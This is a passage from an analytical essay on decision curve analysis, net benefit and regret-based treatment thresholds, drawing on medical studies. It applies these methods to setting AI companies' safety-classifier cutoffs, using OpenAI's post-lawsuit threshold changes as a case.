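Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients are ill, and a test flags 80 of them along with 180 healthy patients. At a threshold of 10%, each false positive offsets a ninth of the benefit of a true positive, so net benefit is 0.08 − 0.18/9, or 0.06. Using the test is as good as treating 60 sick patients in every 1,000 and no healthy ones. The 180 false positives offset a quarter of the benefit from the 80 true positives.

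Net benefit can't be higher than the prevalence, because no classifier can find more cases than there are, so it is awkward to interpret when the condition is rare. Kerr, Brown and colleagues (2016), in *Assessing the Clinical Impact of Risk Prediction Models With Decision Curves*, prefer to divide net benefit by the prevalence. In this example that gives 60%, which means the test does as much good as a policy that finds 60% of cases with no false alarms.

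If the test is expensive or unpleasant, researchers can also subtract its harm from the net benefit. They estimate this harm by asking how many patients a doctor would be willing to test to find one true case if the test were perfect. Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg (2016), in *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models, molecular markers, and diagnostic tests*, suggest about 30 for an MRI scan before a prostate biopsy. This makes the harm of each scan 1/30, or 0.033 of a true positive, which would cut the net benefit in the example from 0.06 to 0.027. The formula also assumes that somebody can act on every flag, which is false when a review team has more flags than it can read.

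### Treating everyone and treating no one

A net benefit of 0.06 is only good or bad in comparison with something else. The obvious comparisons are the two policies that need no classifier. Treating no one produces no true or false positives, so its net benefit is always 0. Treating everyone catches every case and also treats every healthy person:

net benefit of treating everyone = prevalence − (1 − prevalence) × pt / (1 − pt)

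In the example, the net benefit of treating everyone is 0.1 − 0.9/9 = 0, the same as that of treating no one. Kerr and colleagues show that the two policies tie exactly when the threshold equals the prevalence, as it does here. Treating everyone is better at lower thresholds, and treating no one is better at higher ones.

A decision curve is a plot of net benefit against the threshold, with a line for each policy. For the example, these are some of the points on it:

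| Treatment threshold | Follow the test | Treat everyone | Treat no one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.078 | 0.091 | 0 |
| 5% | 0.071 | 0.053 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.060 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.035 | −0.125 | 0 |
| 30% | 0.003 | −0.286 | 0 |
| 40% | −0.040 | −0.500 | 0 |

Doctors sometimes follow a policy of treating everyone. Urologists routinely biopsy every man with a raised level of PSA, a protein in the blood that can indicate prostate cancer, though only a minority have a dangerous tumor. Anthropic came close to the same policy when it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. A permanent helpline link under every conversation would be another example.

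When everyone currently gets the treatment, people may find it more natural to count the treatments that a test would avoid. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) recommends this version. In the example, the test spares 720 healthy patients from treatment but misses 20 sick ones, and each missed patient counts as nine needless treatments. The net reduction is 540 needless treatments per 1,000 patients. This measure gives the same result in different units, so it never changes which policy ranks highest.

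A model that doctors already use can fail this comparison. The 2016 paper by Vickers and colleagues describes a British study of two models for predicting cardiovascular disease. At one widely used threshold, the well-established Framingham model had a net benefit of zero or less, so doctors who followed it would have done no better than doctors who treated nobody.

### Which thresholds suit a fixed cutoff

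The test in the table does well in the middle of the range and badly at both ends. A simple rule determines where the ends are.

Following the test beats treating no one when its net benefit is above zero:

TP > FP × pt / (1 − pt)

TP / (TP + FP) > pt

The left-hand side of the second line is the positive predictive value. For the other end, compare the test with treating everyone. Following the test loses the cases it misses, FN, but spares the healthy people it leaves unflagged, TN. It comes out ahead when:

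TN × pt / (1 − pt) > FN

pt > FN / (FN + TN)

Here the right-hand side is one minus the negative predictive value, the share of unflagged people who are ill. So a fixed cutoff beats both defaults only if the treatment threshold lies between one minus the negative predictive value and the positive predictive value. In the example, these limits are 2.7% (20/740) and 31% (80/260). *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (2026) bases its guide to reading decision curves on this rule.

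The rule applies the earlier principle that a test is worthless if no result could change the decision. Flagged patients have a 31% chance of being ill, and unflagged patients have a 2.7% chance. A doctor whose treatment threshold is 1% would treat both groups, and one whose threshold is 40% would treat neither. The test is useful only to a doctor who would treat one group and not the other.

A test can seem good and still be worse than biopsying everyone. The 2016 paper by Vickers and colleagues uses the made-up example of a marker for aggressive prostate cancer. Of 100 men who are candidates for biopsy, 25 have a dangerous tumor, and the marker is positive in 22 of those and in 50 of the others. It misses only three tumors and avoids 25 needless biopsies. But 3 of the 28 men with a negative result (10.7%) have a dangerous tumor, so using the marker is worse than biopsying everyone at any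 threshold below 10.7%. At a threshold of 10%, the marker's net benefit is 0.164, compared with 0.167 for biopsying all 100 men.

Whether this rules the marker out depends on which thresholds are reasonable, which the paper illustrates with an imaginary urologist. He wouldn't do more than 10 biopsies to find one dangerous cancer, which is a threshold of 10%, though some of his colleagues go as low as 6% or 7%. He thinks nobody should have a biopsy at a risk below 5%, partly because about 4% of biopsies cause an infection, and he can't imagine many patients refusing one at a risk above 20%. The reasonable range is therefore 5% to 20%, and the marker is worth using only from about 11% to 20%. A hypothetical statistical model in the same paper beats both defaults over the whole range, so a hospital could adopt it without its urologists first agreeing on a threshold.

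The rule is particularly useful for safety classifiers because one classifier can inform several actions. The earlier test, with 99% sensitivity and specificity for a condition that affects 1 person in 10,000, has a positive predictive value of 0.98%, and about one in a million unflagged people has the condition. At this cutoff, its flags are a good basis only for actions with a threshold between about 0.0001% and 0.98%. The upper limit means that B must be at least 101 times H. A helpline banner may well meet that requirement, but a ban almost certainly doesn't. For an action with a threshold of 2%, following the flags would do more harm than having no classifier.

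### Average flags and marginal flags

A cutoff that passes this test is better than having no classifier, but a different cutoff on the same classifier could be better still.

To find the best cutoff, imagine lowering it slightly. Sensitivity rises a little, which brings in some more true cases, and the false-positive rate rises too. The change is worthwhile as long as:

rise in sensitivity × prevalence × B > rise in false-positive rate × (1 − prevalence) × H

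The best cutoff is where the two sides are equal. A graph of sensitivity against the false-positive rate as the cutoff moves is called an ROC curve, short for "receiver operating characteristic", and its slope is the first rise divided by the second. As Rousson and Zumbrunn explain, the best cutoff is therefore the point on the curve where:

slope = (1 − prevalence) / prevalence × H/B

This is the same as the earlier rule about likelihood ratios, because the slope of the ROC curve at any score equals the likelihood ratio of that score.

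The slope concerns only the people whom a small change in the cutoff would affect, whereas the positive predictive value is an average over everyone the classifier flags, including the obvious cases with very high scores. The gap between the two can be large. The published percentages for the tuberculosis score discussed earlier correspond to 86 patients with the disease and 346 without it. Leaving out the cutoff of 18, which the earlier comparison ruled out, the flags break down like this:

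| Cutoff | True positives | False positives | Share of all flags that are right | Share of the flags added by this step that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 points | 68 | 33 | 67% | – |
| 16 points | 74 | 48 | 61% | 6 of 21, or 29% |
| 14 points | 76 | 64 | 54% | 2 of 18, or 11% |

Suppose that the threshold for treating tuberculosis is 20%. A cutoff of 16 points is then better than 14, even though 54% of the patients flagged at 14 have the disease and that cutoff beats both treating everyone and treating no one at any threshold from 3.4% to 54%. Only two of the 18 patients who scored at least 14 but less than 16 had tuberculosis, or 11%, so treating that group does more harm than good. Among cutoffs of 14, 16 and 19, 14 is best for a threshold below 11%, 16 for one between 11% and 29%, and 19 for anything higher. If only 14 and 19 are available, they tie at a threshold of about 21%,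 and 14 is better for a doctor whose threshold is lower than that.

An AI company could easily make the same mistake by concluding that it has room to lower a detector's cutoff because reviewers found half of the flags correct. That half is an average over all flags, and most of the correct ones may come from conversations that score well above any sensible cutoff. To know whether to move the cutoff, the company would need people to label a sample of conversations that score close to it, on both sides.

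Many researchers choose a cutoff by maximizing the Youden index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. The maximum is where the ROC curve has a slope of 1, and putting that slope into the formula gives a treatment threshold equal to the prevalence. Maximizing the index therefore implies a value judgment that few of its users would make deliberately. For a condition that affects 1 person in 10,000, it means counting one more correct flag as worth 9,999 false alarms. Rousson and Zumbrunn tested the index on data from the Framingham Heart Study, in which 30% of 4,658 people died of coronary heart disease within 30 years, and got a cutoff of 30.6%. For a doctor whose own threshold was much higher or lower, following the model at that cutoff was worse than one of the two defaults, treating everyone or treating no one.

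### The threshold comes first

The right way to read a decision curve is to choose the threshold on other grounds and then see which policy has the highest net benefit at that threshold. It is a mistake to recommend the threshold where the model does best. The choice of threshold depends on the benefit and harm of treatment, and as Kerr and colleagues point out, it can't be determined from data that contain only predictions and outcomes.

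One mistake in reading a decision curve is to look for the threshold with the highest net benefit. Net benefit nearly always falls as the threshold rises, because false positives count for more, so this leads to a very low threshold for any model. *Depression diagnosis from patient interviews using multimodal machine learning* (2025) comes close to this mistake. It reports that its classifier's net benefit is highest at low thresholds and suggests that the classifier may be especially useful for finding people at risk early. But in the table for the 1,000 patients, treating everyone also has its highest net benefit at the lowest threshold, even though that policy doesn't identify who is at risk.

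The other way is to look for the range of thresholds where the model beats both defaults by the most. *Development and validation of prediction models for diabetic retinopathy*, a study of an eye disease caused by diabetes, defined the reasonable range of thresholds as the interval between the points where the model's line crosses the two default lines. It then chose a cutoff with the Youden index. No model can fail under this approach, because the researchers examine only the thresholds at which it succeeds.

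Vickers lists this as a common mistake in *Seven Common Errors in Decision Curve Analysis* (2023). His example is a model for deciding on cancer biopsies that beats both defaults at thresholds from 25% to 50%. Doctors typically do a biopsy at about 10%, so the correct conclusion is that the model would do harm compared with biopsying everyone. Outright misreading seems fairly rare. In *A Systematic Review of the Literature Demonstrates Some Errors* (2019), Capogrosso and Vickers checked 50 published analyses and judged that 92% interpreted the curve correctly. However, 54% did not choose an appropriate range of thresholds to plot, which suggests that many researchers hadn't thought hard about which thresholds were plausible. Vickers also invented the method, so the review may overstate how well people understand it.

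Laure Wynants and colleagues criticize the same habit more broadly in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*. The first myth is that sorting patients into risk groups is more useful than giving each a probability. If the cutoff is just above 30%, a woman with a 30% chance of cancer is grouped as "low-risk" with women who have almost no chance, and the doctor loses information that might have changed her care. Wynants and colleagues make an exception for emergencies and triage, where there is no time to deliberate. Most safety classifiers also have to act within seconds, but a human reviewer has more time and could see the score as well as the flag.

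The second myth is that a statistician can calculate the best threshold from the data. The paper's main example is ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumor is malignant. The losses described earlier for that example give a treatment threshold of just under 6%. In the study's data, a cutoff of 31% misclassifies the fewest women, but choosing a cutoff this way assumes that a missed cancer is no worse than an unnecessary operation. Of the women below the 31% cutoff, 9% have cancer. Because that is well above 6%, the predictive-value rule implies that this cutoff is worse than intervening on every woman. The paper's accuracy figures confirm this, giving a net benefit of about 0.355 for the 31% cutoff, 0.373 for intervening on everyone and 0.387 for a cutoff of 6%.

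The threshold is separate from the model, contrary to the third myth. A model has a different sensitivity at every cutoff, and the threshold can change while the model stays the same. For example, in 2013 two American heart associations lowered the risk level at which they recommended preventive treatment for cardiovascular disease, and a later guideline from a US government task force raised it. Wynants and colleagues recommend reporting results at several thresholds so that readers with different values can use them. If an AI company published its classifiers' error rates at several cutoffs, outsiders could also judge the classifiers by their own values.

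To draw a full decision curve for a model that outputs probabilities, researchers usually move the cutoff along with the threshold, so that at a threshold of 10% the model flags everyone with a predicted risk of at least 10%. If the model's probabilities are too high or too low, its curve will be worse than it could be with other cutoffs. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (Millard, Sperrin and colleagues, 2025) proposes plotting a second line that shows the net benefit of the best available cutoff at each threshold. The gap between the two lines is the net benefit the model loses through poor calibration.

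### How sure does anyone need to be?

Net benefit is estimated from a sample and varies from sample to sample, and researchers disagree about how to handle this uncertainty. In most of medicine, a new treatment has to be better than the old one by more than chance would readily explain. Many researchers apply the same standard to decision curves by drawing a confidence interval (a range of values reasonably compatible with the data) around each curve.

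Vickers has argued for years against requiring a model to show a statistically significant improvement before it is adopted. The 2019 guide by Vickers and colleagues gives the example of someone hurrying home who can take either of two buses. Records show that one takes 30 minutes on average and the other takes 35, but the difference isn't statistically significant. The traveler should still take the faster bus, because they have to take one of them and waiting for more data would make them late. Likewise, a hospital that won't adopt a model until it is significantly better than current practice has chosen current practice, which may well be worse.

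In the example of the 1,000 patients, following the test at a threshold of 28% has a net benefit of 0.01, slightly better than treating no one, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.01 to 0.03. Vickers's view is that the doctor should use the test, while the conventional view is that nobody has shown it works, even though the chance that treating no one is better is only about one in six.

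*Bayesian Decision Curve Analysis with bayesDCA* (2023) compares ADNEX with a hypothetical version of standard care at a threshold of 41% and finds a 74% probability that ADNEX is better. Choosing the option with the higher net benefit would mean adopting ADNEX, but the paper argues that a risk-averse decision-maker might reasonably wait for more data, given the 26% chance that standard care is better. This argument has some merit, because a wrong estimate is wrong for every patient at once and the errors don't average out. But waiting also affects every patient, and there is a 74% probability that it is the wrong choice.

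In 2008, Vickers and colleagues introduced a way to calculate confidence intervals for net benefit. They suggested that the intervals might matter when a model would replace a well-accepted practice or when deciding whether to do more research. *Uncertainty and Value of Information in Risk Prediction Modeling* (2021) provides a more direct measure for the research decision by estimating how much net benefit a model is expected to lose because its developers had only a limited sample. If the expected loss is small, more data aren't worth collecting, even if the confidence interval is wide.

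It seems better to choose the policy using the best estimate, and to use the uncertainty to decide how much to spend on improving that estimate. The spending decision matters a great deal for AI companies, because the estimate of the best cutoff often depends on very few true cases. In the tuberculosis data, the choice between 14 and 16 points depended on two patients. When a classifier applies its cutoff to hundreds of millions of conversations, even a small expected loss per conversation could justify paying people to label more examples.

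The older practice continues, though. *Routine Blood Indicators Combined With Sleep Questionnaires*, which tests models for detecting cognitive impairment in Parkinson's disease, advises caution about its best model because that model's confidence band overlaps the other models' curves. Checking for overlap is a poor method even as a significance test, because all the curves come from the same patients. They tend to rise and fall together from sample to sample, so the difference between two models can be estimated much more precisely than either curve.

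### Comparing results at different thresholds

A decision curve gives a separate net benefit for each threshold within one population, but using it to compare groups causes problems. Kerr and colleagues construct a population with two risk models that look equally good and two subgroups, one with a threshold of 40% and the other with a threshold of 60%. At 40%, the second model's net benefit in the whole population is 0.196, almost the same as the first model's 0.202, but in the subgroup that uses this threshold it is only 0.143. The combined curve doesn't show this gap, which arises because the distribution of risk differs between the subgroups. A company that wanted a lower threshold for teenagers than for adults would need a separate curve for each group, based on that group's own conversations.

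Adding up net benefit across thresholds is also risky, as a comparison with a similar tool from computer science shows. A cost curve plots the losses from a classifier's errors instead of its gains. Millard and colleagues examine one type, the Brier curve, which at a threshold t has the height:

loss = 2 × [(1 − t) × FN/n + t × FP/n]

They prove that the two measures are tied together at any one threshold:

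net benefit = prevalence − loss / (2 × (1 − t))

For the 1,000 patients at a threshold of 10%, the loss is 2 × (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.18), or 0.072. Dividing by 1.8 gives 0.04, and subtracting that from the prevalence of 0.1 gives a net benefit of 0.06, as before. At any given threshold, a lower loss means a higher net benefit, so both curves lead to the same choice of model.

Net benefit and the Brier curve give different results when averaged over thresholds, because each makes a different assumption about why thresholds differ. Net benefit fixes the value of a true positive at 1 and lets the harm of a false positive grow with the threshold. The Brier curve keeps the sum of the two constant, so the value of a true positive shrinks as the harm of a false positive grows. Millard and colleagues find that neither assumption holds in general. One treatment may have a higher threshold than another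 because it is more harmful, less effective, or both, and only someone who knows the treatments can tell which.

The same problem would arise if a company tried to add the net benefit of a self-harm detector's banners to that of its messages to trusted contacts. A net benefit of 0.001 for the banner means one extra person per 1,000 sees a helpline number when they need it, while the same figure for the message means one extra person per 1,000 has a friend or relative who learns that they are in danger. To combine the two, the company would first have to decide how much more a correct message is worth than a correct banner, because the ratio of B to H for each action doesn't determine this.

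## Does anticipated regret justify a different cutoff?

So far, B and H have measured what happens to the patient, but the doctor's own regret can also affect the decision. A doctor who sends home someone with a blood clot, or gives chemotherapy to someone without cancer, will later regret it, and may take that regret into account when deciding. In 1982 David Bell and, separately, Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden published theories of choice based on anticipated regret. Medical researchers have since used this idea to rework the treatment threshold.

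### Regret in proportion to the loss

Regret, in these models, is the utility of the action that would have been best in hindsight minus the utility of the action taken. Leaving a sick patient untreated causes regret of omission, and treating a healthy one causes regret of commission. A correct decision causes no regret. The doctor picks the action with the lower expected regret:

treat: (1 − p) × regret of commission

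do not treat: p × regret of omission

Treating is the better choice when:

p > regret of commission / (regret of omission + regret of commission)

The regret of omission is defined as U1 − U3, which is B, and the regret of commission as U4 − U2, which is H, so the threshold is still H / (B + H). *A regret theory approach to decision curve analysis* (Tsalatsanis, Hozo, Vickers and colleagues, 2010) proves the same for decision curves. The expected regret a doctor avoids by following a model instead of treating nobody is given by the formula for net benefit.

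Anticipated regret can still move the threshold if regret grows faster or slower than the loss that causes it, or if people report regrets that don't match the measured B and H.

### Regret that grows faster than the loss

Suppose that regret grows with the square of the loss, so that a loss three times as large causes nine times the regret. With B at 9 and H at 1, the regret of omission is 81 and the regret of commission is 1. The threshold falls from 10% to 1/82, or about 1.2%. Squaring doesn't always lower the threshold, though:

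| B | H | Threshold, proportional regret | Threshold, squared regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 10% | 1.2% |
| 2 | 1 | 33% | 20% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 9 | 90% | 98.8% |

Squaring regret gives even more weight to the worse of the two errors. For an action such as calling the police, where the harm of a wrongful call (H) may be larger than the benefit of a warranted one (B), a company that squares regret would act less often.

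The lower threshold in the first row can lead doctors to treat patients even when treatment does more harm than good. Suppose 100 patients each have a 5% chance of being ill. Treating them all gains nine units for each of the five expected to be ill and loses one unit for each of the other 95, a net loss of 50. A doctor who minimizes expected squared regret would still treat them, because the total squared regret is 405 (5 × 9²) if they go untreated and 95 if they are treated.

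Fujii and Osaki (2018), in *Regret-sensitive treatment decisions*, prove when regret has this effect in general. People in their model care about the outcome itself, but they also feel regret if the other choice would have turned out better and rejoicing if it would have turned out worse. A function g converts the difference in utility into a feeling, and a number k sets how much such feelings count. Someone who rightly chooses treatment gains the rejoicing g(B) and avoids the regret g(−B), so the emotional stake in that decision is G(B) = g(B) − g(−B). The stake in rightly declining treatment is G(H). The odds at the threshold become:

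[H + k × G(H)] / [B + k × G(B)]

If B is larger than H, a higher k lowers the threshold exactly when G(x)/x increases with x, meaning the emotional stake grows faster than the loss. If g is a straight line, k has no effect.

In the paper's numerical example, B is 0.45, H is 0.2 and g(x) is x³. A patient with a cough and a fever puts the chance of a serious illness, such as pneumonia, at 25%. If k is 0, the threshold is 31%, so the patient stays at home. If k is 3, the threshold is 20%, so the patient goes to the doctor.

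Fujii and Osaki rely on Bell to show that G(x)/x increases in practice. Bell found that this assumption explains choices that ordinary utility theory can't, such as buying both insurance and lottery tickets. This is evidence about how people choose, but it doesn't show whether they choose well. Fujii and Osaki don't recommend the lower threshold. They suggest charging more for repeat visits to restrain the extra demand for treatment, which they consider a reason public health systems cost more than governments forecast.

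The proof also covers only two options. With three or more, as Fujii and Osaki acknowledge, the original regret theory can produce circular preferences. A company might prefer a helpline banner to doing nothing, human review to the banner, and doing nothing to human review. No set of cutoffs could satisfy all three preferences. Later versions of the theory avoid the problem, but researchers haven't agreed on the shape of g, so nobody can say whether a company's threshold should fall from 10% to 8% or to 1%.

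### Asking people how much regret they expect

Tsalatsanis and colleagues instead ask doctors directly about their regret. On a scale from 0 (no regret) to 100 (the most regret they could feel), doctors rate how much they would regret failing to give a treatment that the patient turned out to need, and how much they would regret giving one that the patient turned out not to need. A doctor who answers 60 and 30 would regret the omission twice as much, so the threshold is 30/(60 + 30), or 33%.

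The scales are quicker than the usual methods of measuring preferences, which ask people how many years of life they would give up, or what risk of death they would accept, for better health. They also let the doctor give one overall judgment of a treatment with many good and bad effects, without putting a value on each effect.

The paper illustrates the method with two imaginary doctors deciding on prostate biopsies. The first rates the regret of missing a cancer at 50 and of doing an unnecessary biopsy at 10, which gives a threshold of about 17%. The second rates them at 70 and 60, for a threshold of 46%. A statistical model beats both biopsying everyone and biopsying nobody at thresholds from 8% to about 42%. The first doctor should therefore follow the model, and would biopsy a man with a 20% risk of cancer. The second should biopsy nobody. The same man gets different care depending on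 which doctor he sees, and his own regret doesn't affect the decision. Tsalatsanis and colleagues note that the patient could also rate the regrets, but they leave decisions shared by doctor and patient for later work.

These scales are too coarse for rare conditions. If people answer in whole numbers, the lowest threshold above zero is 1/101, or 0.99%. In the earlier example of a test with 99% sensitivity and specificity and a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, only 0.98% of flags are correct. A reviewer who rated a missed case at 100 and a needless helpline banner at 1 would have to conclude that the flags don't justify showing the banner. Rating the needless banner at 0 gives a threshold of 0, which means showing it to everyone. (The paper puts the threshold at 100% in that case, but this is a slip.)

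Tsalatsanis and colleagues add the idea of acceptable regret, the loss a decision-maker would accept if the decision proved wrong. They ask the first doctor to imagine 100 men with a 20% risk of cancer, 20 of whom have it. The doctor would tolerate failing to biopsy one of those 20, or 5%. Under the paper's formula, this doctor can comfortably withhold a biopsy from anyone whose risk is below 5%. The second doctor would tolerate needless biopsies for 40 of the 80 healthy men, or 50%, and so can comfortably biopsy anyone whose risk is above 50%.

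The paper also uses acceptable regret to declare two policies equivalent when the difference between them is small enough. With a tolerance of 0.01 and a threshold of 20%, it finds that following the biopsy model is equivalent to doing no biopsies, so the doctor can ignore the model. But a net benefit of 0.01 is equivalent to finding one more cancer per 100 men with no extra needless biopsies, which many of those men would not consider negligible. The same tolerance would be absurd for AI classifiers. If a danger appears in 1 conversation in 10,000, even a perfect detector has a net benefit of only 0.0001, a hundredth of the tolerance, so the company would conclude that it didn't need a detector.

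### Combining intuition and calculation

Many psychologists distinguish fast, intuitive thinking from slow, deliberate thinking. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2012), in *Dual processing model of medical decision-making*, combine the two in one threshold. The deliberate part uses the measured B and H. The intuitive part ignores probabilities, treats every possible outcome as equally likely, and responds to the regret of omission (B1) and the regret of commission (H1). A weight γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much intuition counts:

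threshold = H / (B + H) × [1 + γ / (2 × (1 − γ)) × (H1/H) × (1 − B1/H1)]

If γ is 0, the ordinary threshold applies. Otherwise, the threshold falls when a doctor would regret withholding a needed treatment more than giving an unnecessary one, and rises when the reverse is true.

The main example is a clot in the lungs. On pessimistic assumptions about bleeding, anticoagulants lower a patient's risk of death by 17.5 percentage points if there is a clot and raise it by 5 points if there isn't, which gives a threshold of 22%. Yet according to the paper, most experts recommended the drugs only when the probability of a clot was above 95%. The model can reproduce this if the doctor's last patient bled badly, so that the harm now feels 10 points larger than the benefit. With a γ of 0.77, the threshold is then 97%.

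If γ is 0.78, however, the threshold is above 100% and the doctor never treats anyone. A formula whose result changes this sharply with a number nobody can observe is useless for setting a cutoff. Djulbegovic and colleagues present it only as a rough account of how doctors think, with exact figures that serve only to show the logic.

### An experiment with doctors

Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues (2014), in *How do physicians decide to treat*, tested which kind of threshold best matches doctors' decisions. They recruited 41 people online, all but two of them practicing physicians. Each read three cases of a possible clot in the lungs and three of acute myeloid leukemia, a blood cancer that might return after treatment. Each disease had a base case, one in which treatment did more harm relative to its benefit, and one in which it did less. The researchers supplied figures for benefit and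 harm from the medical literature and, before the base case, told participants the probability above which treatment was justified. Participants also rated their regret on the two scales, and the researchers randomized the order of the cases.

From these answers, the researchers worked out three thresholds for each case: the ordinary one, one based on the participant's regret ratings, and the dual-processing one. A model was right if the participant treated when the probability of disease was at or above the model's threshold, or held back when it was below. The ordinary threshold favored treatment in all six cases, so it was right as often as participants chose to treat:

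| Case | Participants who treated, out of 41 (ordinary threshold right) | Regret threshold right | Dual-processing threshold right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung clot, base case | 40 | 38 | 40 |
| Lung clot, more harm | 16 | 31 | 30 |
| Lung clot, less harm | 41 | 37 | 30 |
| Leukemia, base case | 27 | 33 | 35 |
| Leukemia, more harm | 8 | 25 | 40 |
| Leukemia, less harm | 36 | 23 | 33 |
| All cases, out of 246 | 168 (68%) | 187 (76%) | 208 (85%) |

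Participants responded to benefit and harm as a threshold model predicts, treating less often when harm was higher. The dual-processing model matched their decisions best overall. The regret model matched them better than the ordinary model did, but the difference was borderline statistically significant (odds ratio 1.49, 95% confidence interval 1.00 to 2.23).

The paper's two other odds ratios appear to be swapped. Both the abstract and the results section give 1.75 for the dual-processing model against the ordinary one (interval 1.67 to 4.08) and 2.61 against the regret model (interval 1.11 to 2.77). Neither estimate is near the middle of its interval, but both would be if they were exchanged. The exchange would also fit the counts in the table, which give crude odds ratios of about 2.5 against the ordinary model and 1.7 against the regret model.

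The ordinary threshold did badly only in the two cases with more harm, where it was right 24 times out of 82, against 56 for the regret model and 70 for the dual-processing model. In the other four cases it was right 144 times out of 164, more often than either of the other models. When it failed, participants treated less than it recommended, which is the opposite of the usual worry that fear of missing a case will lead to too much treatment. In the high-harm leukemia case, the median participant rated the regret of treating needlessly twice as high as the regret of failing to treat.

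The study was small, and the comparison gave the newer models an advantage. They used each participant's own ratings, while the ordinary model predicted everyone's decisions from a single set of published figures. The dual-processing model's γ came from the same ratings, because the researchers calculated it from the gap between the regret threshold and the ordinary one. Some decisions may have differed from the ordinary model's predictions because participants doubted the published figures, not because they anticipated regret. A fairer comparison would have given the ordinary model each participant's own estimates of benefit and harm. The researchers collected such estimates at the start for each disease, but used them only to anchor later answers.

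The ratings varied widely. In the base case for the lung clot, one participant rated omitting a needed treatment as slightly less regrettable than giving a needless one, which implies a threshold of 57%. Another rated the omission 49.5 times as regrettable, which implies a threshold of 2%. If a company set a cutoff by asking its safety staff the same questions, the result could depend mostly on which staff it asked.

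### When regret changes the decision curve

The proof that regret and net benefit give the same decision curve leaves out how well the treatment works. *Extensions to Regret-based Decision Curve Analysis* (Tsalatsanis, Barnes and colleagues, 2011) added treatment effects to the regret version, to help decide when dying patients should enter hospice care. *Expected utility versus expected regret theory versions of decision curve analysis* (Hozo, Tsalatsanis and Djulbegovic, 2018) showed that the expected utility and regret versions can give different results.

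They consider a treatment that prevents a share RRR of the bad outcomes that a model predicts. A treated patient may still have the outcome, with utility U1, or avoid it, with utility U2. The thresholds are:

expected utility: H / (B + H − RRR × Δ), where Δ = U1 − U2

regret: H / (B + H − RRR × H)

If RRR is 0, both thresholds reduce to H / (B + H). Otherwise they differ, sometimes enough to change which policy is best. In the hospice example, using a predictive model is best on the expected utility curve at almost every threshold, while hospice for everyone is best on the regret curve at high thresholds. Hozo and colleagues prefer the regret version, partly because it doesn't require estimating Δ.

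However, the regret version gives a more effective treatment a higher threshold, when it should be lower. With B at 9 and H at 1, the threshold is 10% for a treatment that prevents no bad outcomes and 11.1% for one that prevents them all. This happens because the formula assigns regret of commission to every treated patient who avoids the bad outcome, including those whom the treatment saved. If saving a patient instead causes no regret, and failing to save one causes regret of U2 − U3, the regret threshold becomes H / (B + H − RRR × Δ), the same as the expected utility threshold.

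A doctor might feel that way, since a patient staying well doesn't show whether the treatment was necessary. AI companies have the same difficulty. If OpenAI reports a user to the police and no attack follows, the company may never learn whether it prevented one or reported a harmless person.

### Blame and the cutoffs of AI companies

A company's equivalent of anticipated regret is the blame it expects if something goes wrong, including lawsuits, bad press and government pressure. A missed case can end in an identifiable person's death and a lawsuit, while thousands of false alarms each annoy one user for a few minutes. Suppose that B is 9 and H is 1, and that the company weighs the blame for a miss at ten times B and the blame for a false alarm at zero. If it adds this blame to the users' losses, a miss counts as 99 and a false alarm as 1, so its threshold falls from 10% to 1%, much as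 it does with squared regret.

OpenAI announced a change to its cutoffs under this kind of pressure. On August 26, 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide in April, sued the company. The same day, OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), which refers to "recent heartbreaking cases" without naming any. The company acknowledged that ChatGPT had sometimes failed to block content it should have, usually because a classifier underestimated its severity, and said it was "tuning those thresholds so protections trigger when they should." It gave no figures and didn't mention how many more false alarms to expect.

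The timing suggests that blame played a part, but the company may instead have been correcting for a classifier whose scores were too low. In that case, lowering the cutoff would only restore the treatment threshold the company had intended. Outsiders can't tell whether the company did this or changed how it weighs the two errors, because it published neither the threshold nor the classifier's error rates.

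A different cutoff might not have helped Raine. Arshad (2025), in *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself*, reports that OpenAI's systems had identified 377 messages as self-harm content, and that his parents complained partly that the company detected the danger and let the conversations continue. OpenAI denied responsibility and told the court that the chatbot had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide*, 2025).

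False alarms eventually create pressure too. Seven weeks after the August statement, Axios' *OpenAI says yes to "erotica" for adult users* (2025) reported a post by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Altman wrote that the company had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of caution about mental health, which made it less useful to many users without mental health problems, and that OpenAI could now safely relax most of the restrictions. He was describing the chatbot's behavior in general, which depends on much more than classifier cutoffs, but the post shows that a company can notice the harm from false alarms when they affect enough users.

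The Tumbler Ridge shooting put similar pressure on OpenAI's threshold for calling the police. The German broadcaster DW reports that OpenAI banned the shooter's account in June 2025, eight months before the attack, but didn't alert the police because the case fell short of its referral threshold. Altman later apologized. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote that the company would refer the same account today, because its criteria no longer require a user to have discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. OpenAI had begun revising the criteria several months before the letter, so the shooting can't be the only reason for the change. But O'Leary also promised, in response to demands from ministers, that OpenAI would periodically review the thresholds in its automated violence detection.

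The letter mentions the privacy of the vast majority of users who do nothing wrong, but it doesn't estimate how many of them the looser criteria would expose to the police. The company continued to face blame for the one case it hadn't reported. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) reports that the province of British Columbia sued the company in September 2026 for failing to warn the police.

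Blame depends on which errors the public can see, so it won't lower every threshold. A wrongful police raid is far more visible than a wrongly blocked answer. A company that sets its cutoffs to avoid blame will therefore tend to block too many harmless requests. It may also be too slow to call the police, at least until an attack makes the failure to call more visible than a mistaken raid.

### Whether regret belongs in the calculation

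Supporters of regret-based thresholds argue that formal calculations omit things people care about. Treatments have too many effects to list and weigh separately, and a doctor's overall sense of which mistake would be worse may include some that the analyst forgot. A patient who spends years wishing they had accepted an operation is also worse off for that regret, so a calculation that counts only physical health underestimates their loss. Djulbegovic and colleagues (2014) add that people who anticipate regret tend to decide more carefully.

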